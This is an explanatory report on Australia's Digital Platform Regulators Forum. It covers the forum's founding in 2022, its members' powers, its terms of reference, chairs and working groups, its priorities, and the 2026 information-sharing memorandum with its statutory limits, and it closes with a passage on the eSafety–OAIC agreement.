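# The Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG): founding, membership and structure since 2022

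## The four regulators and why they formed a forum

The Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG) is a voluntary arrangement through which four independent Australian regulators share information and coordinate their work on digital platforms. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces competition and consumer law, and the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) regulates broadcasting and telecommunications. The eSafety Commissioner (eSafety) oversees online safety, and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) oversees privacy and freedom of information. The four regulators announced the forum on 11 March 2022. The forum has no power to fine companies, demand documents or make rules, though its members can do so under their own Acts of Parliament.

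DP-REG's founding document, the *Terms of Reference* of March 2022, defines digital platforms as including, but not limited to, internet search engines, digital content aggregators, social media, private messaging, media referral services (which pass users on to news publishers) and electronic marketplaces. App stores and online games are not listed, but the definition could still cover them. The only subject the members excluded was cyber security and cybercrime. They kept the same definition in DP-REG's *Memorandum of Understanding*, a non-binding agreement on information sharing signed between 28 May and 2 June 2026.

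### The members and their powers

Each member has its own founding Act, and responsibility for the four is divided among three ministers.

| Member | Founding Act | Subject matter | Main powers over platforms | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCC | Competition and Consumer Act 2010 | Competition, consumer protection, fair trading | Compels information and documents; enforces mandatory industry codes; asks courts for penalties | Treasury |
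| ACMA | Australian Communications and Media Authority Act 2005 | Broadcasting, telecommunications, radiocommunications, spam, telemarketing, interactive gambling | Seeks penalties over spam and illegal gambling services; oversees the platforms' voluntary code on disinformation | Communications |
| eSafety | Online Safety Act 2021 | Online safety | Requires services to report on their safety measures; registers industry codes and makes standards; orders removal of harmful material; seeks penalties | Communications |
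| OAIC | Australian Information Commissioner Act 2010 | Privacy, freedom of information | Compels information in privacy investigations; registers privacy codes; seeks penalties | Attorney-General's |

A regulator's powers do not always come from the Act that established it. The OAIC regulates platforms mainly under the Privacy Act 1988. The ACMA works under many statutes, and ACMA and OAIC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2019) lists the Spam Act 2003 and the Interactive Gambling Act 2001 among them.

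The four regulators do not have equal power over the platforms. Angela Flannery, a partner at the law firm Holding Redlich, observed in 2022 that the ACCC was the largest and best funded of the four and had so far done the most enforcement against platforms. Her comments appeared in *Understanding Australia’s new digital regulators forum*, a feature that TheLawyerMag ran in partnership with her firm. The ACMA had the least power. When it joined the forum, ACMA (2022) pointed to its oversight of the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation, but that code is voluntary. Later that month, the communications minister promised the ACMA new powers in this area.

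The ACCC and the ACMA both expect more work from the Scams Prevention Framework, which covers banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms. In the 2026 memorandum, the members anticipated that the ACCC would be the scheme's general regulator and its regulator for digital platforms, and that the ACMA would be its regulator for telecommunications.

### Why their work overlaps

Australian law regulates platforms by kind of harm rather than by company, so a single act by one platform can fall under two or three statutes. The clearest case is Google's handling of location data. In early 2021 the ACCC won a Federal Court ruling under consumer law that Google had misled some Australian consumers about how it collected this data. Flannery thought the same conduct may also have breached the Privacy Act, which the OAIC enforces. She expected similar overlap with "dark patterns", the design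 tricks that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. The ACCC treats all dark patterns as a consumer protection matter, and the OAIC also has an interest when they lead people to hand over more personal information than they would wish.

Sometimes two regimes have competing aims, which is harder to manage than duplication. Age assurance, the checks a service runs to find out how old a user is, helps eSafety keep children away from harmful material and under-age users off social media. But the checks also raise questions about what personal information a service collects and what happens to it. The OAIC gave age assurance as a leading example when it and eSafety announced a bilateral agreement in 2026. The two agencies' roles here overlap within a single statute. The OAIC and eSafety's *Memorandum of Understanding* records that the OAIC has a role in monitoring compliance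 with Part 4A of the Online Safety Act, which covers the minimum age for social media.

Businesses also have an interest in coordination between the regulators. Flannery argued that a company whose privacy policy satisfies the Privacy Act should not then "get a knock on the door from the ACCC" because the policy breaches consumer law. The concern is understandable, but the forum has no powers and cannot guarantee that outcome. The two Acts set different tests, and neither agency can waive the other's. The agencies can still tell each other what they are planning and try to give companies consistent guidance.

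The forum's documented starting point is the ACCC's Digital Platforms Inquiry, which ran for 19 months. The ACCC gave its final report to the government on 30 June 2019 and published it on 26 July, according to Australian Competition Law's *Inquiry into digital platforms*. Its 23 recommendations covered competition law, consumer protection, media regulation and privacy law. In *Holistic, dynamic reforms needed to address dominance of digital platforms*, the release that accompanied the report, the ACCC traced many of the harms it had found to the dominance of Google and Facebook. Their market power distorted competition in advertising and media, consumers had little control over the data platforms collected about them, and news publishers relied on platforms from which they struggled to earn money. Rod Sims, then the ACCC's chair, said in a 2019 speech, *The Digital Platforms Inquiry*, that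 the inquiry had enabled the agency, he thought uniquely, to consider the links between these issues.

For the later forum, the recommendation that mattered most was about who should do the work. The ACCC did not ask for a new platform regulator. It wanted the existing agencies to carry the load, and it proposed tasks for each:

- The ACMA would receive codes from the platforms on their dealings with news businesses, and would monitor their efforts to identify reliable news.
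- The OAIC would develop an enforceable privacy code for platforms.
- The ACCC itself would gain a specialist branch with standing powers to gather information, which would also help coordinate work across government.

The Treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, accepted that reform was needed. There is a good case for dividing the work among three agencies, since each already knew its own law. But someone then has to make sure that the privacy code, the news code and the consumer cases do not conflict. Without a single regulator to settle such conflicts internally, the three agencies need a place to meet.

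In 2019, Sims named only three agencies, the ACCC, the ACMA and the OAIC, and described them as already working closely together. He did not name eSafety, although the office already existed. The Online Safety Act 2021 later gave the eSafety Commissioner a wider remit over online harms. The Act took effect in January 2022, as Heather Wright noted in a report for the trade publication iStart, *Regulators join force in ‘ring of defence’ against big tech* (2022). DP-REG's summary of its members' remits, *Digital Platform Regulators Forum*, describes eSafety's areas of focus as including complaints about online harms, industry codes and standards for harmful material, and the Basic Online Safety Expectations for online services. The ACCC and the OAIC were already pursuing many of the same companies over market power and data.

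The four agencies set up the forum within two months of the Act's commencement. In the founding terms of reference, they cited the government's response to the 2019 report and the recent online safety reforms as background. They also tied the forum to the Morrison government's Deregulation Agenda, which aimed to streamline overlapping rules and reduce duplication. So the forum had two purposes from the start, firmer regulation of platforms and less repetition for regulated companies. These purposes are compatible, but they can lead to different priorities.

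The overlap may grow again if the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026 becomes law. The bill would require providers of social media, games, apps and AI chatbots to take active steps against serious harm, with penalties of up to A$109.2 million, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms*. A Senate committee reported on the bill in November 2026.

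### Cooperation before 2022

DP-REG says on its website that the members "formalised existing collaborative arrangements" when they founded the forum, but it doesn't name the arrangements. The agencies' published agreements show much of what these were. By August 2020, the ACCC, the ACMA and the OAIC had signed three memorandums, one between each pair of agencies.

The ACCC and the ACMA had the oldest relationship. Their *Memorandum of Understanding* (2016) replaced one that the ACCC had made in June 1999 with the Australian Communications Authority. It allows cross-appointments, in which a member of either agency sits as an associate member of the other and takes part in its deliberations on matters that concern both. This goes further than anything in the forum, because an associate member contributes to regulatory decisions. The two agencies listed telecommunications and media subjects,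 such as spectrum, media ownership and network regulation, as their points of contact, but not digital platforms. The agreement has a ten-year term, which ends in mid-December 2026 unless the two have extended it.

The ACMA and the OAIC followed on 18 November 2019, four months after the ACCC published its inquiry report. They provided for regular liaison meetings, referral of cases, staff exchanges and possible joint compliance work.

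The third agreement, ACCC and OAIC's *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU) for the exchange of information* (2020), describes most precisely what the law allows. The ACCC can compel companies to hand over information under section 155 of its Act, and the law then protects that information. The OAIC must explain why it wants to see it. The ACCC's chair must consider whether fairness requires hearing from the party concerned, and may then release the information if satisfied that it will help the OAIC do its job. The chair may also attach conditions. The ACCC cannot give the OAIC information obtained under a different provision, section 95ZK, without the consent of whoever supplied it. The OAIC can share even less with the ACCC, because its own Act bars it in most circumstances from passing on information it gathers.

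eSafety had no comparable paperwork with two of its future partners. ACMA lists no agreement with eSafety among its national memoranda, and the OAIC and eSafety signed theirs only in January and February 2026. It would be wrong to read too much into the gap with the ACMA, because the Online Safety Act has the ACMA lend the Commissioner its staff. Some joint work among all four probably preceded the announcement too. In June 2022 the members referred, in OAIC's *Digital Platform Regulators Forum communique*, to continued work between them "over the last year", a period that reaches back well before March. No published document describes that work in any detail.

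The forum went modestly beyond the three earlier agreements, which had linked the regulators only in pairs. It brought eSafety into a standing arrangement with the other three, had all four meet together, and focused on digital platforms.

### The announcement of March 2022

The four agencies announced the forum on 11 March 2022. Mariam Cheik-Hussein reported it that day in AdNews, in *Australian authorities collaborate to keep an eye on digital platforms* (2022), and eSafety gives the same date for its release. The forum's website dates its copy of the founding joint statement, DP-REG (2023), to 22 March 2023, but the year is an error. The site's index, DP-REG's *News and media*, lists the statement under 22 March 2022. The OAIC's release is also dated 22 March 2022, although Wright had quoted the same remarks a week earlier.

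The heads of the four agencies agreed on the forum's broad purpose but stressed different parts of it. Sims, then about to leave the ACCC, spoke of streamlining regulation. In the ACCC's *Agencies form Digital Platform Regulators Forum*, he also called collaboration vital while the agency considered whether Australia needed further rules to protect competition and consumers. The ACCC was due to make recommendations on that question to the government in September 2022. Nerida O'Loughlin, the ACMA's chair, said the forum would help the regulators make platforms meet the standards Australians expected of them.

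Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, was the most combative. In eSafety's *Digital regulators unite to help reign in market power of Big Tech*, she spoke of coordinating regulatory action against the companies' market power and influence. Market power is the ACCC's subject rather than hers, so she seems to have seen the forum as a way to draw on her partners' strengths. She also described the task as balancing protection and innovation. Angelene Falk, who headed the OAIC, used the phrase that the press picked up, "a ring of regulatory defence", in OAIC's *Addressing online harms central to Digital Platform Regulators Forum* (2022). She meant it to cover the areas where privacy, competition, consumer protection, online safety, communications and data issues overlap.

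Britain already had a similar body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which its competition, privacy and communications regulators set up in June 2020. Flannery was sure that the British example had influenced the Australian regulators, which is plausible, but they did not mention it in their releases.

### Who belongs, and how another regulator could join

Under the founding terms, DP-REG's members were the four agencies. Under its current *Terms of Reference*, the forum consists of the heads of those agencies. Other relevant Australian regulators can join as members or attend particular meetings as guests. Both require an invitation and the agreement of all existing members, so any one of the four can keep another regulator out. The terms do not define what makes a regulator "relevant".

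The British forum also requires unanimity, but its members have published criteria for membership. According to the DRCF, a candidate must be an independent public body with statutory powers over digital services, and its work must overlap significantly with that of the existing members. The founders admitted a fourth regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, within a year.

The Australian forum has had no such addition. Flannery hoped in 2022 that the members would invite the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets. She noted that platforms carried advertising for financial products and offered contactless payments, and that the ACCC had just sued Meta over scam cryptocurrency advertisements, a subject that overlaps with ASIC's remit. Her case has if anything grown stronger, since the members listed scams first among their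 shared concerns in DP-REG's statement on the 2026 memorandum, *Regulators strengthen joint oversight of digital platforms*. The same four regulators signed that memorandum and remain the only members as of December 2026.

At least one of the four regulators, the OAIC, looked stretched from the beginning. In March 2022 Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, questioned whether the agency could take on another job. On 4 February the OAIC had 1,404 unresolved privacy complaints, 136 of them more than a year old, and 121 open complaints about freedom of information, 36 of them more than a year old. A team of three was working through 85 open matters under the scheme that requires organisations to report data breaches. The OAIC said it had met its targets. Falk spoke hopefully about what collaboration would achieve, but the magazine published no direct reply from her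 on resources.

The figures show that the OAIC was behind on its casework, but not how much time the forum would take. Meeting every two months was a small commitment compared with handling 1,404 complaints, but the founders gave the OAIC no extra money for it. They agreed in the first terms of reference that each member would pay its own costs, and that any proposal for joint work should allow for the "resourcing constraints of each agency".

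## The terms of reference, chair, secretariat and working groups

The four agencies run the forum with their own staff and money, under terms of reference they have published in three versions. They issued the first in March 2022. ACMA's *Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG)* dates the second to 16 September 2022. The third followed in July 2024 and was still current in March 2026, when DP-REG's *Publications* listed it under 25 July 2024.

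### Three versions of the terms

DP-REG was first designed as little more than a regular meeting. Senior officials from the four agencies would meet every two months, in person or online, to update each other and discuss joint activities. The agencies would take turns providing the chair and secretariat for six months each. Each agency also named a senior post as its main contact, such as the ACMA's deputy chair or eSafety's chief operating officer. The agency heads had no stated role. The OAIC's copy of these terms of reference is undated, but its meeting schedule and rotation match those in techpartner.news' launch report, *Govt agencies form Digital Platforms Regulators Forum*.

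The heads still met early, on 28 June 2022, and agreed on priorities for the coming year, which they announced in DP-REG's *Communique* (2022). The terms that the members revised that September partly described what they were already doing.

| | March 2022 | September 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | The four agencies | The heads of the four agencies | The heads of the four agencies |
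| Heads' meetings | None specified | Twice a year | Twice a year |
| Senior officials | Meet every two months | Meet every two months as a steering committee | Meet every two months as a steering committee |
| Chair | Rotates every six months | Rotates; members review the arrangements annually | Rotates; members review the arrangements annually |
| Working groups | None specified | Allowed | Allowed, permanent or ad hoc |
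| Program | List of activities | List of activities | Three goals |

In the September revision, the members renamed the original two-monthly meeting the steering committee and added a tier above it, the heads, and a tier below it, the working groups. DP-REG's current terms of reference describe the committee's purpose in exactly the same words as the March 2022 terms.

The members also removed the reference to the Deregulation Agenda, probably because the Morrison government had lost office in May 2022, although they published no explanation. The current terms commit them to avoiding duplication only in their own work. However, DP-REG's report for 2023–24 described efforts to reduce the load on companies by lessening the overlap between the transparency requirements that different members place on platforms.

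In July 2024 the members replaced the list of activities with three goals:

- **To build capacity**, by developing the skills and knowledge of the members' staff.
- **To promote regulatory coherence**, by giving industry and the public consistent expectations where the members' interests overlap.
- **To respond to emerging risks and opportunities**, by studying new platform technology and considering what to do about it.

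The new list omits specific commitments from the old one, including a commitment to share, across government and with "key stakeholders", a contact list of staff working on platforms. An outsider could ask whether that contact list existed, but it is much harder to check whether four regulators have become more coherent. The members also accepted a task that the founding terms had left implicit. They now undertake to share intelligence to find and address tension between their regimes, which is the kind of problem that age assurance poses for eSafety and the OAIC.

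The members are supposed to review the terms every year, or sooner if the membership or the law changes. All four must consent in writing to any amendment. They have published only two revisions, though a review does not have to lead to one.

### Who sets the direction and who does the work

Under the current terms, the heads set the forum's broad direction and annual priorities. They have issued communiques on three meetings, held on 28 June 2022, 20 June 2023 and 19 July 2024. That is one a year, although the terms have called for two meetings a year since September 2022. In May 2026, DP-REG's news page listed no later communique from the heads, but they may well have met at other times without announcing it.

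A head can also send someone else. According to DP-REG's *Digital Platform Regulators Forum publishes yearly wrap up and strategic priorities* (2024), Creina Chapman attended the July 2024 meeting as the ACMA's acting chair, and Carly Kind, the Privacy Commissioner, attended for the OAIC. Angelene Falk had signed a joint submission as the OAIC's head three weeks earlier.

The steering committee carries on the forum's work between those meetings. Its members exchange news, raise issues that cut across their remits and discuss joint projects. It also seems to prepare decisions for the heads. During 2023–24 the committee discussed the forum's purpose, objectives, governance and future priorities, and in July 2024 the heads adopted the three goals and a new set of priorities. The forum does not publish a list of the committee's members.

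The chair sets the forward agenda, presides over meetings and seeks the members' agreement on activities. The terms include no voting rule or casting vote, so the chair cannot force a decision without agreement. The forum is designed this way because each regulator answers for its own statutory functions, which a majority vote by the other three could not change. As a result, a joint project can go no further than its most reluctant participant will accept. The 2026 memorandum has a procedure for disagreements about matters within its scope, but the last step is referral to the steering committee, which cannot impose an answer either.

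With the members' agreement, the chair can invite outsiders to observe a meeting or give a presentation. They may come from other Australian regulators, government departments, overseas agencies or the platforms. Having a regulated company brief all four regulators at once saves everyone time, but it also gives the company access to them together. The terms contain no rule on disclosing who attended.

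The secretariat organises meetings, calls for agenda items, circulates papers and takes minutes. The minutes do not appear in the website's lists of news and publications, so outsiders have to rely on communiques, yearly reports and joint submissions to learn what the forum has been doing.

The forum has no separate funding. The current terms keep the rule that each member pays its own costs but omit the founders' promise to allow for each agency's limited resources. An agency that supplies the secretariat therefore has to provide extra staff time. The six-month rotation would have shared that work evenly among the four agencies. The current terms describe only the chair as "rotating", so the members can leave the secretariat with the same agency indefinitely.

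### Who has held the chair

Three chairs appear in the public record. When the forum launched in March 2022, InnovationAus reported that Creina Chapman, then the ACMA's deputy chair, would be the first. As chair, Melanie Drayton, an acting deputy commissioner at the OAIC, signed the foreword to the 2023–24 report, which the forum released in July 2024. Nerida O'Loughlin, who also chaired the ACMA, signed the 2024–25 foreword as chair of DP-REG.

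These documents show who was chair at three moments, but not when each of them took over. Chapman's six months would have ended in September 2022, just as the members dropped the six-month rule. The documents name no chair for the rest of 2022, for 2023, or after O'Loughlin. The recorded chairs came from the ACMA and the OAIC. The yearly reports and the heads' communiques identify none from the ACCC or eSafety, though either agency could have held the post during the gaps.

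Joint letters do not help fill the gaps, because the order of signatures does not reliably show who was chair. O'Loughlin's name comes first among the four signatures on the forum's submission to a Senate inquiry in February 2023, but it also comes first on a submission dated 28 June 2024, less than a month before Drayton signed the yearly report as chair.

The chair does not have to be the head of an agency, and O'Loughlin is the only head whom the forum's reports identify as chair. Drayton was not a head, and she was not among the four people listed as attending the heads' meeting of 19 July 2024, six days before the forum released her report. The heads make up the forum, so the official who leads it and presides over its meetings may not strictly be a member. This probably matters little, because most of the chair's work is with the steering committee, where deputies and senior executives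 are the natural participants.

The secretariat's email address is a second, weaker piece of evidence about which agency held the chair. When the ACMA's web page on the forum listed the priorities for 2023–24, it directed enquiries to an address at the OAIC, Drayton's agency. In January 2026, and still in May 2026, the address in DP-REG's *Contact us* was at the ACMA, O'Loughlin's agency. So the secretariat appears to have moved with the chair at least once. The address does not establish that the ACMA still held the chair in 2026, because the current terms do not require the chair and secretariat to sit in the same agency.

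### The working groups

The members set up three standing working groups during 2022–23 to carry out the heads' priorities. They described the groups to the Senate inquiry in DP-REG's *Inquiry into the influence of international digital platforms*:

- The **Digital Technology Working Group** studied technologies that platforms use, including algorithms, and what they meant for regulation.
- The **Codes & Regulation Working Group** promoted a consistent approach to regulatory frameworks and helped members build their skills.
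- The **Data & Research Working Group** tried to remove barriers to collecting and sharing data and research.

The members' activities for that year, listed in DP-REG's *Digital Platform Regulators Forum puts generative AI on agenda* (2023), fit this division fairly well. The members held workshops on algorithms and on how to develop, enforce and review industry codes, and worked together on designing their consumer surveys. They did not say which group ran each activity.

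The Codes & Regulation Working Group probably drafted the letter that the four heads signed as DP-REG's June 2024 submission, *Inquiry into the influence and impacts of social media on Australian society*. A stray link in a footnote leads to the group's folder on a shared government site, and the folder is named after the submission. If the group did draft the letter, its work went beyond codes to include preparing the forum's joint position for Parliament.

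In the 2023–24 report, the members also credited the connections made through the working groups with enabling "targeted consultation" on policy. An ACCC official drafting advice with privacy implications needs to know whom to call at the OAIC, and may get more from that contact than from a two-monthly meeting of senior executives. But the report gave no examples, so it is hard to judge how often this happened or whether it changed any advice.

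The same three groups were still in place on 28 June 2024, but they are hard to trace after that. The 2024–25 report does not mention working groups, although it describes internal skills sessions on research, data, codes and policy development, which are close to the subjects of two of the groups. The 2026 work program does not mention the groups either, and the 2026 memorandum refers instead to "dedicated DP-REG project and workstream meetings".

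The members may have replaced the standing groups with teams for particular projects, which would suit a forum with no staff of its own, or the groups may continue under another name. The current terms allow either arrangement, and the members have announced no change.

### From algorithms to "right-size regulation"

The heads' priorities have moved from particular problems on platforms towards the way the regulators themselves work.

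| Period | Strategic priorities |
|---|---|
| 2022–23 | The impact of algorithms; transparency of platforms; collaboration and capacity building |
| 2023–24 | The same three, plus generative AI |
| 2024–26 | Members' regulatory capability; information and intelligence sharing; collaboration on regulatory development; proactive engagement with industry and government; understanding and responding to technology, including AI models |
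| 2026–28 | Members' regulatory capability; information and intelligence sharing; collaboration on regulatory development; "right-size regulation" |

The first set was the most concrete. The heads wanted to examine how algorithms recommend content, profile users, moderate posts and rank products in online marketplaces. On transparency, they planned to analyse platforms' terms and conditions and public reports. They also raised the possibility of further regulatory or enforcement action, which individual members would have to take under their own laws. A year later they added generative AI and asked how it fitted within each member's remit.

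In July 2024 the heads organised the priorities under the three new goals and set them for two years, although the terms they updated that month still refer to annual priorities. Transparency and algorithms were no longer separate priorities. Two of the five new priorities were about the members' own capacity. One of these was to improve information-sharing systems and "authorising environments", which seems to mean the legal and internal permissions that staff need before they can pass information to another agency. This was sensible, because secrecy rules cover much of the members' information.

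For 2026–28, DP-REG kept its goals but cut its priorities to four. The members dropped proactive engagement and understanding technology as separate priorities, and widened the priority on regulatory development to include identifying opportunities for reform.

The new item, right-size regulation, commits the members to supporting innovation by industry that brings "productivity and efficiency benefits", while ensuring that its implementation protects Australians. They do not explain how to tell whether a regulation is the right size. The emphasis on efficiency recalls the deregulation language of March 2022, but the founders were mainly concerned with overlap between regulators, whereas the new wording is about the benefits of innovation.

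Although the members dropped the technology priority, their third goal still commits them to studying risks and opportunities from platform technology, and each member still deals with AI under its own laws. But joint study of technology had already become less prominent. In the 2026 work program, which the members wrote while the 2024–26 priorities were still in force, DP-REG repeated the priority on AI models but listed no specific project for it. The planned activities were engagement with outside groups, staff training, information sharing and a study of how consumers and small businesses can resolve disputes with platforms.

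The members also set four measures of progress, apparently the first they had published for the forum. By early December 2026 there was public evidence that they had met one.

- **Sign a memorandum of understanding by 30 June 2026.** The members met this target four weeks early, when the OAIC became the last to sign.
- **Hold a civil society event in 2026 and survey those who attend.** The members have published neither an account of such an event nor any survey results.
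- **Hold a series of learning and development sessions in 2026.** The forum took part in a series of panel discussions in 2025, coordinated by Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney, but has reported no new series for 2026.
- **Release a paper on dispute resolution in 2026.** The paper has not appeared.

The training sessions are internal, so they could easily have taken place without any announcement. The dispute resolution paper is different because the target is to publish it. The members did release a joint statement on dispute resolution for Privacy Awareness Week in May. In it, DP-REG (2026) supported minimum standards for how platforms handle complaints, an idea that goes back to the ACCC's 2019 inquiry. The members also repeated their plan to look for disputes not covered by the Scams Prevention Framework and other existing schemes, but reported no findings.

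Even if the members meet all four measures, the results will provide little evidence of whether regulation has improved. Three of the measures count things the forum produces, and the fourth adds only a survey of satisfaction with an event. None of them tests whether companies face fewer conflicting demands or whether consumers are better protected. All four are also due in 2026, the first year of priorities that run to 2028. A more useful measure might be the number of cases in which two members found a conflict between their requirements and resolved it. The members could count those cases without new powers, and the count would relate directly to the goal of coherence.

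## What the forum can do without powers of its own

The four regulators can use the forum to exchange information, compare plans and agree on a common approach, but not to make decisions that bind companies. According to DP-REG's current terms of reference, the forum "is not a decision-making body" and does not affect the members' existing powers, functions or responsibilities. The terms give nobody enforceable rights and place no legal obligations on the members, who can still deal with each other directly.

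A platform therefore has no forum decision to obey or appeal against. If eSafety orders a social media company to remove material, the company can ask the Administrative Review Tribunal to review the order under section 220 of the Online Safety Act 2021. eSafety alone makes the order, even if all four regulators discussed the problem beforehand.

The members also keep cyber security and cybercrime out of the forum. The Australian Signals Directorate and the Australian Federal Police, which have leading roles in those fields, are not members. The boundary is hard to draw because many online scams are crimes that the members count among their shared concerns, and a stolen customer database is both a cyber security incident and a data breach that the OAIC has to deal with. The members probably mean to leave hacking investigations and network defence to others, while still discussing how platforms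 treat their users.

### Coordination, joint decisions and a merged regulator

The forum's members can coordinate their work, but each regulator keeps the decisions Parliament gave it. If the ACCC and the OAIC are both worried about how a platform handles data, they can agree on who goes first and avoid asking the company for the same documents twice. Each still decides alone whether to use its own powers, which allow the ACCC to sue under consumer law and the OAIC to investigate under the Privacy Act.

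Under joint decision-making, two agencies would make a single decision together. The cross-appointments between the ACCC and the ACMA come close to this, but they are separate from the forum. A merged regulator would have one head, one budget and the powers of all four members, and only Parliament could create it. It could settle a clash between privacy and safety internally, whereas the forum's members can only try to persuade each other.

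### How the 2026 memorandum works

The head of the ACCC signed the memorandum on 28 May 2026, followed by the heads of eSafety on 29 May, the ACMA on 1 June and the OAIC on 2 June. It took effect with the last signature. The members announced it on 17 June, the date of AdNews' *Regulators join forces on digital platform oversight* (2026).

Most of the 2026 memorandum is about information sharing. A request goes through these steps:

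1. **The member that wants the information asks for it.** It can write to the other agency's liaison officer or to its representative on the steering committee. It gives its reason, the intended use and anyone else who may see the material.
2. **The holder checks three conditions.** It must reasonably believe that sharing may help the other member's work on platforms or the forum's objectives. There must be no legal constraint. The recipient must also have agreed to receive that information, or information of that kind.
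3. **The holder decides.** It can refuse all or part of the request for any reason, unless the law obliges it to share.
4. **The two agree on terms.** The holder explains any restrictions, including limits on passing the material on, and confirms that the recipient can accept them before sending anything.
5. **The recipient protects the material.** It follows the holder's conditions unless the law requires otherwise or the holder agrees in writing to a change.

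A member can also offer information that nobody has asked for, under the same three conditions.

If a court, a Senate committee or a freedom of information applicant later seeks the material, or if it leaks, the recipient must normally tell the agency that supplied it as soon as reasonably practicable. In 2009, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Good > Better > Best. Changes in Public Integrity* described agencies' concern about losing control of information once another body holds it and may have to release it. The promise of notice addresses that concern by giving the supplier time to object, though not a veto.

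The memorandum also covers joint training, staff secondments and joint publications. For instance, an eSafety investigator could spend six months at the ACCC learning how a consumer case works. Each agency names a liaison officer, although other staff can talk to each other directly. The ACCC's liaison officer is the general manager of its Digital Markets Branch, and the ACMA's is its manager of disinformation and platforms.

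If two members disagree about something within the memorandum's scope, their liaison officers try to settle it, then involve their managers, and finally refer it to the steering committee. The memorandum lasts until the forum ends or some or all of the members sign a replacement. Any member can leave on 14 days' written notice, and the memorandum continues among the rest.

### What each member's Act allows

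The memorandum cannot expand what a regulator may lawfully disclose. Officials still need authority under their own agency's legislation, and the rules differ among the four agencies.

| Holder of the information | To the ACCC | To the ACMA | To eSafety | To the OAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCC (Competition and Consumer Act, s 155AAA) | — | Yes, by name | Yes, it seems, as a Commonwealth agency | Yes, as a Commonwealth agency |
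| ACMA (ACMA Act, s 59D) | Yes, by name | — | Yes, by name | Probably, under a general category |
| eSafety (Online Safety Act, s 212) | Not on the list | Yes, by name | — | Yes, by name |
| OAIC (Privacy Act, s 33A) | Probably, as an enforcement body | Probably, as an enforcement body | Yes, as a body that handles complaints | — |

The ACCC can share information with the widest range of bodies. Under section 155AAA of the Competition and Consumer Act 2010 (March 2024 version), its chair can approve disclosure to the ACMA or to "any other agency" within the meaning of the Freedom of Information Act 1982. So the test in the ACCC's 2020 agreement with the OAIC, whether the information will help the recipient do its job, applies to all three partners.

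The ACMA's chair applies a similar test when deciding whether to share information. The ACMA's Act names the ACCC and eSafety as possible recipients but not the OAIC, which must qualify under a general category of Commonwealth bodies that enforce laws (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). A separate provision allows disclosure to regulators under the Scams Prevention Framework. Neither provision overrides the secrecy rules in Part 13 of the Telecommunications Act 1997. In its guide to the disclosure provisions, ACMA (2023) described sharing as discretionary and intended to spare companies overlapping requests from different regulators.

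The most awkward gap in information sharing is between eSafety and the ACCC. Section 212 of the Online Safety Act lists the bodies to which eSafety may disclose information, including the ACMA, the OAIC and the federal police, but not the ACCC. Under other sections, eSafety can give anyone information that is already public, summaries and statistics with identities removed, or a person's information with that person's consent. To send the ACCC an identifiable complaint without consent, eSafety would need some other legal authority. The omission may be an oversight, since the ACCC is a natural partner on scams and unfair design. The memorandum cannot fix it, but Parliament could by adding the ACCC to the list.

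OAIC staff face the clearest personal risk from disclosing information. Under section 29 of the Australian Information Commissioner Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024), a person who discloses information acquired in the agency's work can go to prison for up to two years unless an exception applies, such as consent or disclosure in the course of a privacy function.

Parliament has made sharing easier since the ACCC and the OAIC signed their 2020 agreement. Section 33A of the Privacy Act 1988 now lets the Information Commissioner share material acquired under that Act with an "enforcement body" or an "alternative complaint body". The second group expressly includes eSafety. The ACCC and the ACMA appear to belong in the first, because they enforce laws that carry penalties. The Commissioner must first be satisfied that the recipient can protect the material, and the recipient may use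 it only for the purpose for which the OAIC shared it. If the ACCC received material for a scam inquiry, for example, it could not use that material in an unrelated competition case.

### A hypothetical deepfake advertisement

In a hypothetical case, a social media service runs a paid advertisement in which an AI-generated video falsely shows a well-known businesswoman recommending a fraudulent investment scheme. People who click on the advertisement hand over their contact details, and callers then persuade some of them to send money.

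The ACCC has the strongest grounds to act. It could investigate misleading conduct under the Australian Consumer Law and use section 155 to demand documents from the scheme's operators or the platform, even if they are overseas. If it sued, it could also ask the court to freeze the operators' money. Once the Scams Prevention Framework applies to the service, the ACCC is expected to be the agency that examines what the platform did to prevent the scam. But if the investment counts as a financial product, ASIC, the companies and markets regulator outside the forum, would probably take the lead.

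eSafety can order services to remove several kinds of material, but this advertisement probably isn't one of them. The contents list of the Online Safety Act on the Federal Register of Legislation includes schemes for cyber-bullying, intimate images, cyber abuse of adults and violent material, but none for scams or fraud. If the fake video were sexual, eSafety could order its removal. A fake video of the same woman recommending shares would be much harder to fit under any of the schemes.

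The OAIC could investigate if the platform mishandled personal information, for example in choosing who saw the advertisement. It would have little basis to act merely because the advertisement was false. The ACMA has no direct power over advertisements on social media, but it could become involved if the scammers moved to phone calls or text messages. In June 2026, AdNews reported that from July, new ACMA rules would require businesses to register branded sender names or risk having their messages labelled "Unverified".

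No member could deal with every part of this case. None of them prosecutes fraud, which is a matter for police and prosecutors. If the scammers had also hacked someone's account to place the advertisement, the hacking would fall outside the forum's scope.

Suppose 40 people complain to eSafety about the advertisement, which it cannot remove. The ACCC has the most use for those complaints, but section 212 does not authorise eSafety to send it the files. eSafety could send a copy of the advertisement if it was still public, a summary with names removed, and the details of anyone who consented. It could also advise people to complain directly to the ACCC.

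The other exchanges would also have limits. The ACMA could tell the ACCC about phone numbers linked to the scam unless telecommunications secrecy rules prevented it. The OAIC could share evidence from a privacy investigation, with limits on how it was used. The ACCC could give eSafety documents it had compelled the platform to produce, but only if the ACCC's chair was satisfied that they would help eSafety perform its functions. That would be hard to show if eSafety had no power over the advertisement. The memorandum would provide a contact and a procedure for each exchange, but the Acts would determine how much the regulators could share.

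### The agreement between eSafety and the OAIC

eSafety and the OAIC signed a separate agreement a few months earlier. The OAIC signed on 30 January 2026 and eSafety on 4 February, but they did not announce it until 23 April, the date of MLex's *Australian regulators coordinate on privacy, online safety* (2026).

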